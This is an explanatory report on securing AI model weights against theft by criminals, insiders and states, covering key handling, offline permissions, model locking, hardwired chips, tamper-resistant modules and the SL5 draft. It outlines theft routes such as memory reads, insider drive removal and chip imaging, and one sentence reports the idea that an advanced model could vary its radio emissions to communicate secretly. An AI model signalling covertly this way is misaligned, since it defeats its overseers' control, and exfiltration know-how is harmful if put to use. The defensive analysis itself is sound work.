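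Someone who opens a Tessera device and probes its memory would get only encrypted weights, which is an improvement over the Jetson. But Naskar assumes that nobody opens the chip itself, measures its power consumption, or uses glitching, which disturbs the chip's power or clock so that it skips a check. Someone who has the device and enough time can try all of these. If they obtained the device key, they could also decrypt every later model for that device. If a million phones contain the same model, a thief has to succeed with only one of them.

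Published research gives little reason to think model weights are safe on consumer devices. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on running models on phones and similar devices. About half of the defences and about a quarter of the attack papers address theft of the model or related intellectual property. The review also notes that many studies have bypassed the isolation these devices use.

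### Online and offline permission

Tessera's wrapped key has no expiry date, so a device that has received it can load the model for as long as the device works. To end this use, the model's owner needs a permission that expires.

With online permission, the machine checks with the owner's service whether it may run or keep running the model. If it checks only at startup, a holder can then cut the network and keep the model running indefinitely. If it checks every hour, the holder gets at most one more hour. However, an honest customer also loses the model after an hour without a connection, which is hard to accept on a ship or in a hospital.

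An offline permission is a signed statement that the machine may run the model until a certain date. Suppose it lasts seven days. After a capture, the holder can use the model for seven days minus the time since the last renewal:

- If the machine renews its permission every day, the holder has between six and seven days.
- If it renews only when the old permission runs out, the holder has three and a half days on average, assuming that the capture is equally likely at any time.

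The time a holder has left to run the model is always the same as the time an honest customer could keep running it during an outage, so an owner who shortens one also shortens the other.

The owner must also notice the capture, because a holder who leaves the machine connected keeps receiving renewals. If the owner takes two days to notice and then stops renewing, the holder can run the model for up to nine days in total.

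An offline permission needs a clock that the holder cannot reset. An offline machine can't get the time from a trusted server, so the clock has to be inside a tamper-resistant chip, with its own battery. If the battery runs out, the chip should stop until it can get the time from the owner again. The holder could also try to slow the clock down, for example by replacing an external crystal that sets its pace, so the designers have to prevent this.

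The owner can limit the amount of work instead. The B300 GPU that Yin and Wang tested produced about 4,100 tokens per second, or roughly 2.5 billion in a week. A permission for 2.5 billion tokens needs a counter that can't go backwards, but no clock. The counter also has to be inside the chip, because a holder could reset a counter stored on a drive by copying the drive before using the model and restoring the copy afterwards. But a holder who asks few questions can spread them over years. Combining an expiry date with a token limit would cover both heavy and light use.

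If a machine may be seized, the security of its weights depends heavily on whether it can restart without a connection. A machine that needs online permission to start holds only encrypted weights once it is off. If staff switch it off in time, the owner can refuse the next request to start, and the weights stay safe. The machine should wipe its memory as it shuts down, because memory chips keep their contents for a short time without power, and for longer when an attacker cools them. A machine that can restart offline has to store the encrypted weights, the wrapped key and the means to unwrap it, so if a thief takes it, only the chip's resistance to attack protects the weights.

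An expiry date limits only what the approved program will do. A holder who extracts the weights within the seven days can run the model on other hardware indefinitely.

### Models that compute correctly only with a key

Some researchers try to make a leaked copy useless even outside protected hardware. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaLoc, a method that uses a small set of the model's own weights as the key. It works because a few weights contribute far more to a model's answers than the rest. The owner records the positions and values of these weights, then sets them to zero in the copy for distribution. An authorised machine writes the values back, and the model works normally.

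The owner can also update the model by changing only these weights. Customers then need only the new key, and the old lock still works. In tests with three image models and three language models, the updated models were about as accurate as after ordinary retraining. Without the key, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a test with 100 categories of images, fell to 1.02%, about the same as guessing. With earlier methods, updating the model weakened the lock so much that unauthorised users got 76% to 93% accuracy.

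The method has been demonstrated in the laboratory on models far smaller than the 1 TB example. It offers little protection against someone who opens the device, because the machine has to restore the missing weights before it can calculate, and anyone who can read its memory then gets the complete model. Wang and colleagues leave defending against such attacks to the hardware's designers and suggest keeping the key in a TEE.

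A locked copy also reveals more than an encrypted one, because most of its weights are readable. A thief can train the model further to replace the missing part. Wang and colleagues include this attack in their threat model but assume the thief has a limited amount of suitable data, and a rival AI company or a state may have plenty. If the owner already encrypts the weights, adding locking mainly makes updates smaller and gives some protection if a locked copy leaks. Locking the model instead of encrypting it would weaken its protection.

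### Weights built into silicon

If the weights are part of the chip's structure, there is no file to copy and no decryption key to intercept. According to *Ankhdjet* (2026), one such chip, the HC1 from Taalas, has the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model built into its read-only memory. To switch to another model, the manufacturer has to change two of the masks, the templates for the chip's layers. *Ankhdjet* presents free software that turns weights into a chip layout if every weight is −1, 0 or 1.

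Masks for larger models are expensive. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) estimates that the masks for building GPT-oss, which has 120 billion parameters, into chips would cost at least $6 billion. The paper proposes putting the weights in the metal wiring instead, so that 60 of the 70 mask layers are the same for every chip. This would cut the cost of the masks by a factor of 112, to about $54 million. At the same cost per parameter, masks for the trillion-parameter example would cost about $450 million, more than twice the training cost that RAND cites for Gemini Ultra. Each new version of a model would need new masks and new chips.

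*Exstill* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the chip fixes only the model's architecture and loads the weights, so the owner can install a new version without replacing the chip. However, this removes the security advantage of fixing the weights in the chip, because they are again a file that needs encryption like any other.

These projects aim for speed and low energy use, and secrecy is at most a side effect. Llama 3.1 and GPT-oss are already open-weight models. Still, building the weights into the chip could protect a secret model well against remote attackers. If the chip has no function to read out the weights, an intruder who controls the host can only query the model.

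The protection is much weaker against a holder with a laboratory. The holder can remove the chip's layers one at a time, photograph them under an electron microscope and work out the weights from the pattern. Doing this for billions of tiny structures would take expensive equipment and a lot of patience, but there is no encryption to break. The owner can't erase the weights, because they remain in the chip even without power. A captured chip works indefinitely unless it has a separate lock, and even a lock doesn't prevent the holder from photographing the layers.

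The owner also has to give the complete pattern of weights to the companies that make the masks and the chips, so a thief could steal the model from them before any customer has a device.

### The secure weight module

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth. The paper describes the module as specialised hardware that still has to be designed and built.

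In its strictest form, such a module would do all the computation inside one sealed case containing the accelerators, their memory and the decryption key. Encrypted weights and users' questions would go in, and only answers would come out. An attacker would have to get through the case to reach the memory connections that the interposers in the previous section tapped.

HSMs already work this way for keys, but they are small and produce little heat. Each large accelerator gives off about a kilowatt or more, and the 1 TB example needs ten of them. Their cooling pipes and power cables have to pass through the wall of the case, and every opening is a possible way in. The customer also can't open the case to replace a failed memory chip, so the owner has to take back the whole module.

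The case also has to react when someone breaks in. A common method is to line it with a mesh of fine wires and add sensors for light, temperature and voltage. If a drill cuts a wire, a security chip erases the decryption key. Erasing the key takes almost no time because it is only 32 bytes long, and the encrypted file can stay on the drives.

The readable weights in the accelerators' memory are a bigger problem. The module has to overwrite them as well, or an attacker could cool the memory and read it. At 4 terabytes per second, overwriting the 100 gigabytes in each accelerator takes 25 milliseconds. That is fast enough, but the attacker may have cut the power first, so the module needs its own energy reserve. The sensors also need a battery, even when the machine is in storage. When the battery runs low, the module should erase the key, since otherwise an attacker could wait for the sensors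 to lose power.

Automatically erasing the key causes trouble for honest customers. A hard knock in transport or a flat battery can wipe it, and the module is then useless until the owner releases a new key. Less sensitive sensors cause fewer false alarms but let an attacker do more before the key is erased. An attacker with several modules can learn from each failed attempt, and an owner who supplies a hundred customers should expect a determined state to obtain a few modules for practice.

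Someone who opens the case gets an encrypted file and a close look at the hardware if the erasure works, but may get the entire model if it fails. A holder who leaves the case closed still has a working model until the permission expires, and can distill it unless the module itself limits the number of queries.

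## How should the functions be divided for a given attacker?

Each protection described so far fails against some attackers. An owner therefore has to place each function with a particular attacker in mind, then check that a single break-in is not enough. One way to do this has four steps:

1. List every route by which the attacker could end up with usable weights.
2. Write down the conditions that must all hold for each route to work.
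3. Give every function a position: a chip, a network component or cloud software.
4. Take the people, suppliers and components one at a time. Assume that the attacker controls this one, and note which conditions that satisfies.

If one person or part satisfies all the conditions of a route, the owner has to move a function or add a protection.

Three routes cover most ways of stealing the 1 TB example model:

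| Route | Conditions | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Key route | The attacker has the encrypted file and the data key | Access rules, the KMS and its checks, a cap around the encrypted file |
| Memory route | The attacker can read memory that holds unencrypted weights, and can get them out | TEEs, guards, egress limits |
| Code route | The attacker gets a malicious program approved, and can get the weights out | Code review, signing, signature checks, egress limits |

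The attacker needs only one route, so the owner has to block at least one condition of every route. The memory route and the code route both require moving a terabyte of data out, so a good egress limit helps against both, but its failure weakens the defense against both. The limit helps against the key route only if the encrypted file is also behind it. An unencrypted backup should be listed as a separate route.

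RAND's 38 attack methods, which range from password guessing to military takeover, are a useful test of whether the list of routes is complete. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces them. A side-channel attack, for example, can satisfy the memory condition, and a bribe can satisfy any condition, depending on who takes it. If a method leads to the weights but satisfies none of the conditions, the list is probably missing a route.

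How hard a condition is to meet depends on the attacker. For example, according to the press release for RAND's study (2024), an amateur might have a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state would have a more than 80% chance. An owner who fears only amateurs might accept a single software barrier, but it would offer little protection against such a state.

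Comer and Young (2026), in *Applying STPA*, used a more formal method, taken from safety engineering, to plan an AI data centre that has to withstand attacks by a state. They quote an executive who found it more systematic than other methods, but this is weak evidence because they chose the quotation. They also note that refining the analysis accurately requires subject experts. The four steps above require them too, since someone who doesn't know that AWS's support staff can restore a key's default policy will leave that condition off the list.

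### A criminal with stolen cloud credentials

Suppose the owner rents accelerators in confidential mode from a cloud provider, and a criminal group has stolen an engineer's login. The group has several months and up to $1 million (OC3), but no access to the provider's buildings or internal systems.

| Function | Position | Reason | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on access | Cloud software, with a second person's approval for every policy change | One stolen login cannot grant new rights | The group deceives the second person or steals two logins |
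| Holding keys | The provider's KMS, with an HSM behind it | It is ready to use, and the group does not control the provider | The provider's own staff |
| Decrypting | The TEEs of the processor and the accelerators | A login that can manage servers still cannot read their protected memory | A bug in the approved program |
| Signing | An HSM that only the build service can use | The group cannot copy the signing key | Malicious code that passes review |
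| Verifying signatures | The KMS, before it releases the key | The group may control the host, which could skip the check | Code that the program loads later |
| Limiting outflow | Network rules in a separate cloud account | They cost little, and the stolen login cannot change them | A busy public service needs a high cap, so the file could leave within days |
| Logging | Another separate account, with an alarm on policy changes | The group cannot delete the record | The alarm may come after the theft of a key |
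| Revoking | The identity service and the KMS | Staff can cancel a login within minutes | Keys and files that have already left |

An ordinary engineer's login now gives the group at most the encrypted file. A policy administrator's login lets the group propose a harmful change, which a second person can refuse. A programmer's login lets the group submit malicious code, but the code has to pass review and then send out a terabyte under the cap on outbound data.

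Companies often group their cloud accounts under one master account, which may be the weak point because its administrators may be able to override the access rules, the network rules and the logs. Separate accounts then protect against an engineer's stolen login but not against a stolen master login. The owner can lock the master account's physical security keys in a safe that takes two people to open.

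All of this is possible with current products. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, and describes them as feasible within six to 12 months. OpenAI and Anthropic may not have finished this work. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that both companies were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not confirm the report.

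### A malicious data-centre administrator

In the second case, the attacker is an administrator who works for the company that runs the data centre. The administrator controls the servers' start-up software and hypervisor and can enter the server hall, but has no account in the owner's KMS. The company itself is honest.

| Function | Position | Reason | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on access | Cloud software that the owner runs elsewhere | The administrator has no rights there | A member of the owner's staff whom the administrator recruits |
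| Holding keys | A KMS and HSM outside the data centre | The administrator cannot bypass the release policy | No server can load the model if the connection fails |
| Decrypting | The TEEs of the processor and the accelerators | They keep the host out of the memory | Attacks through the memory slots or the start-up software |
| Signing | The owner's HSM, after a second team has repeated the build | The administrator cannot approve programs | A flaw that both teams miss |
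| Verifying signatures | The KMS, which also accepts only listed processors | The administrator controls the host | A listed server that the administrator has tampered with |
| Limiting outflow | A network device that another team manages, and checks on drives and visitors | The administrator could raise a cap on their own machines | A key on a slip of paper |
| Logging | The owner's own system, which receives every entry immediately | The administrator could delete local records | The administrator can cut the connection, though the owner will notice |
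| Revoking | The owner's KMS | It can refuse the next start | A running server keeps its weights until someone stops it |

A network cap doesn't limit what the administrator can physically carry out. The encrypted file fits on a portable drive, and drives fail often enough that removing one looks normal. The owner can ask for a second person to watch the destruction of failed drives on site, but should still assume that this attacker can get the encrypted file, and concentrate on protecting the key and the memory. A 256-bit key is only 64 characters long in hexadecimal, which is short enough to copy by hand.

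The program that loads the model can delete the data key from memory as soon as it has decrypted the weights. An attacker who breaks the TEE a week later then has to copy out a terabyte of weights instead of a 32-byte key.

Dividing the administrator's rights helps even more. The DDRop and TEE.fail attacks both need physical access and control of the server's software. If nobody who can log in to the servers is allowed into the hall, either attack takes two people. Mior needs no physical access but requires control of both the hypervisor and the start-up software, so different people should manage those too.

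With these divisions, a dishonest technician gets only the encrypted file. A dishonest remote administrator can cause an outage and may be able to read the weights if they know a new flaw in the TEE. They would then still have to send the weights out under a cap on outgoing data that another team controls. In a rented cloud, the owner of the weights can only write these divisions into the contract and ask for an audit.

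### A state that can open machines and corrupt suppliers

A state in RAND's highest attacker class (OC5) can spend years and up to $1 billion on an attack. It can buy the same hardware to practise on, tamper with deliveries, recruit employees and pressure manufacturers. In this case, the owner runs the example model in its own guarded building, for internal research only.

| Function | Position | Reason | Remaining gap |
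|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on access | An approval system inside the isolated network, with two people from different teams | The state may recruit or blackmail one of them | The state recruits both |
| Holding keys | A KMS inside a TEE, on listed machines in the building | Nobody can export the key or edit the policy alone | A flaw in the TEE, or a tampered machine on the list |
| Decrypting | An accelerator that isolates its own memory and resists tampering | The owner no longer has to trust the host or the processor's manufacturer | No commercial accelerator fully does this yet, and its manufacturer remains trusted |
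| Signing | Several parties, each with its own key and its own build | No single party can approve a malicious program | A flaw in the source code that all of them miss |
| Verifying signatures | The accelerator, for every operation, and the KMS | A compromised host cannot skip the checks | Approved operations in a harmful order |
| Limiting outflow | A hardware cap at the edge of the weight enclave, with no outside connection | It works even if the state controls every server inside | A corrupt device, or a person with a drive |
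| Logging | Separate machines from another supplier | A compromised server cannot erase the record | A theft slow enough to look like normal traffic |
| Revoking | The KMS, and staff who can cut the power | Both work without an outside connection | A copy that has already left |

Step 4 is most useful here when the owner applies it to suppliers. A corrupt accelerator manufacturer could read the weights but not get them out, while a corrupt manufacturer of the cap could let them out only in a form it can't read. The state therefore needs the help of both manufacturers, or of one of them and an employee who smuggles out drives. That is far harder than breaking one product, but not implausible for a state with years to prepare.

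An owner can check accelerators for tampering before installing them. Thiergart and colleagues propose that companies test a sample on delivery to confirm that memory isolation works, attestation reports are valid and the chip rejects unsigned firmware. If a state has altered one accelerator in a delivery of 1,000 and the owner tests 50 at random, the sample has a 5% chance of including the altered one. Even if it does, the tests could miss a backdoor that waits for a secret command, because they check whether the security features work.

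A state might also pick up the faint radio signals that computers emit. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model could perhaps vary these signals to communicate secretly. They therefore require shielded racks for the machines that process the weights. The shielding must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion.

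### Why the layers have to fail separately

The tables above often list two obstacles for an attacker, such as a TEE and an egress limit. As with signing keys, the second adds less protection if the same event can defeat both.

Suppose each layer has a 10% chance of failing, and the two failures are independent. Both then fail with a probability of 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. Now suppose one administrator manages both layers, and there is a 5% chance that an attacker takes over this administrator's account and defeats both at once:

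0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

The probability is now about 6%, six times as high. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured such failure rates for systems that protect weights. They are still useful for comparing remedies:

| Arrangement | Chance that all layers fail |
|---|---|
| Two independent layers | 1% |
| Two layers and a shared administrator with a 5% chance of compromise | 6.0% |
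| Three layers and the same shared administrator | 5.1% |
| Two layers and a shared administrator with a 1% chance of compromise | 2.0% |

Adding a third layer barely helps if one administrator can defeat all three. Strengthening the protection on that administrator's account helps much more, and giving each layer its own administrator helps most.

If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of success on each of the three routes, the total risk is about 3%. Cutting the risk on one route to 0.1% still leaves a total of about 2.1%, so an owner gains little by perfecting the KMS while the build server stays weak.

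Layers can share more than administrators. If the KMS runs in the same type of TEE as the model, an attacker with one stolen attestation key may be able to forge attestations for both. The same login service may protect the build system, the network settings and the logs. Two products with different brand names may contain the same cryptographic library.

Cloud and chip protections may also depend on the same mathematics. Attestation reports, code signatures and the delivery of a released key to a TEE typically use public-key cryptography. According to Daily Sabah, the NSA said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, although it and other US officials said in a joint statement that the risk was not immediate and widespread. If someone broke the methods in use, several cloud and chip protections could fail together, but a slow cable and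 a guarded door would still work.

### RAND's top levels and the SL5 draft

RAND's levels run from ready-made products at SL1 to "advanced network isolation strategies" at the top. In 2024, RAND said that some of the measures against the most capable states were not yet feasible. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring a KMS inside a TEE. The allocation for the third case is consistent with both points. RAND intends its levels as guidelines rather than requirements, so an owner who chooses a different allocation can still compare it with them.

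The SL5 draft is more specific about positions, but it covers fewer functions. It contains 43 controls, according to Thiergart and colleagues, and concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff that companies must plan years ahead. Its overall allocation is as follows:

- Chip: The accelerator isolates its memory, stores its keys, checks all code and resists tampering.
- Network: The whole SL5 network has no outside connection, each weight enclave has a hardware cap, and two encryptors from different suppliers protect each link between sites.
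- Building: Continuous walls, shielding and double doors surround the equipment. Guards have to answer an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the secret material.
- Staff: The company assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times.

A guard who arrives after five minutes could interrupt an attack like WireTap, which took up to 45 minutes to extract a key. The guard might be too late to stop DDRop, which only requires the attacker to install a device and leave.

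The draft by Thiergart and colleagues differs most from the eight-function tables in its treatment of the KMS. They specify where the accelerator's keys belong and require two people for operations on keys, but they don't describe a service that decides when to release the weights' key. They expect existing government standards to supply many of the missing controls. An owner who built only what the draft specifies would have a well-protected chip and building but would still have to design the key release, where a single policy edit can defeat many of the other protections.

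Thiergart and colleagues are also less confident about people than about machines. The draft requires the company to rescreen staff every 13 to 18 months, most often at the highest level, but they suggest that the government may have to help with vetting. It is also unclear whether a company can usefully certify its own buildings.

The draft has changed little since March 2026. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists the latest update as June 4, 2026 and still calls the draft version 0.1. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* in the same web edition has the same division between chips, networks, buildings and staff.

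RAND's 2026 design for secure inference data centres suggests that part of SL5 may be closer. The design combines strict separation, one-way links and formal methods (mathematical proofs that a component behaves as specified), and RAND says companies can build such centres today with proven technology. This is hard to reconcile with Nevo's 2025 claim that no existing facility or plan could both fully use a leading model and defend it against the most capable states. Much of the difference is that RAND's centres only run finished models. Researchers couldn't use them for training or everyday experiments because they have fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. RAND also recommends that others now begin detailed design and prototyping, so its claim has yet to be demonstrated with a working example.

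### Whether to wait for better chips

Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to start on hardware now, because a chip's security features have to be in the design before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. A company that asks for device-controlled memory isolation a month after tapeout has to wait for the next generation of chips. The draft therefore makes the security features part of the purchase contract.

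The task force wants a company to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if suitable chips, buildings and vetted staff already exist when it decides. Nevo makes the same argument for the whole country, and describes preparation as an option that doesn't by itself slow AI development. He expects companies to underinvest if left alone, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and lose ground to rivals who spend less on security. He estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

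The argument about lead times is convincing, but the chips may still arrive late or not work as intended. Designers also have to guess which attacks will matter. TEE.fail, for example, exploited a weakness in how Intel chose to encrypt server memory, and no update can fix it. A company whose whole plan depends on a future accelerator could also end up with a flaw it can't fix.

Isolation, software and staff controls are available sooner and easier to repair. In 2024, RAND named seven priorities:

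- Keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems.
- Give fewer people access.
- Harden the interfaces through which people use the weights.
- Hire outsiders to test the defences.
- Use several layers of protection.
- Set up a programme against insider threats.
- Use confidential computing.

RAND found that none of these measures was widely implemented, but that all were feasible within a year. Only confidential computing needs special chips, which are already on sale. An administrator can correct a faulty access rule the same day.

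But these controls cannot replace hardware isolation in the chip. Without it, anyone who fully controls the host can read the weights, and the owner has to rely on the vetting that Thiergart and colleagues consider inadequate. Against a criminal with a stolen login, the quicker controls and existing chips are probably enough. Against a state, an owner needs both the quicker controls and new hardware protections. It makes sense to put the hardware requirements into contracts now while building a system that doesn't yet depend on them, because adding a requirement early is a small burden compared with missing a generation of chips.

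Until better chips arrive, the owner can compensate by making the isolated network smaller, letting fewer people in and allowing less data out. This slows research, which is a serious drawback for a company competing with others.

### Outages, lost keys and emergency access

Every extra approval or key can also lock the owner out. The SL5 draft covers the availability and integrity of the weights as well as their secrecy, and these goals can conflict. The owner has to decide in advance whether to stop the model or run it with less protection if a KMS or an encryptor fails. Stopping is usually right for valuable weights, because a theft, unlike an outage, can't be reversed. An owner whose model supports an emergency service needs a second protected site instead of a fallback with less protection.

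The owner should also inspect and register spare parts before anything breaks, because a KMS that accepts only listed processors will reject a replacement server whose processor isn't listed.

If every copy of the wrapping key is lost and no server still has the weights in memory, the encrypted weights are useless and the owner may have to train the model again, which could cost more than $100 million. The SL5 draft has no requirement for recovering lost keys. An owner can divide a recovery key into shares, as described in the section on signing, and store them in different buildings. The shares give an attacker another way to get the key, so they need the same protection as the KMS. The owner should also rehearse the recovery with a dummy model, since an untested backup may not work.

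Emergency access is the hardest case because urgency is a good excuse. An attacker who can crash a server at three in the morning may hope that a tired engineer will skip the second approval. The NIST guidance in the SL5 draft tells organisations to consider the risks of dual authorisation when public safety requires an immediate response. It doesn't say how to resolve the conflict, but the owner can separate emergencies by what they require:

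| Emergency action | Approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model, cut a connection or suspend a login | One person | Delay helps a thief, and staff can reverse the action |
| Restart the approved program on listed machines | Two people on call | The action releases a key, though only to a known program |
| Approve an urgent security fix | Two people, after an independent build | Malicious code could arrive disguised as a fix |
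| Export a key or turn off a check | The full normal procedure | A thief would ask for exactly this |
| Erase the last copy of a key | Two people, and proof that the recovery shares work | Nobody can reverse it |

Permission for an emergency should expire within hours and trigger an alarm that the people asking for it can't switch off.

The owner also needs enough people on call. Suppose each approver has a 90% chance of answering the phone at night, independently of the others. The owner then fails to reach at least two approvers 2.8% of the time with three on call, but only about 0.05% of the time with five. However, more approvers also give an attacker more targets. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of compromising each one, the chance of compromising at least two rises from 0.7% with three approvers to 2.3% with five. These figures are again illustrative. A rota can avoid much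 of the added risk if only the three people on duty can approve requests that night.

Nobody can approve or repair anything on an air-gapped network from home, so the owner has to pay for qualified staff on site at all hours or accept that some outages will last until morning. Written plans and practice are cheap by comparison. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked incident response plans third among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security.

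Tests after training sometimes reveal dangerous abilities that nobody expected. Nevo proposes that small, highly secure pilot data centres also serve as emergency facilities for such models. The example model can be moved there on one encrypted drive. It is harder to find and destroy every backup, checkpoint and research copy from the months when the model had weaker protection, and a thief may have taken one before the move.
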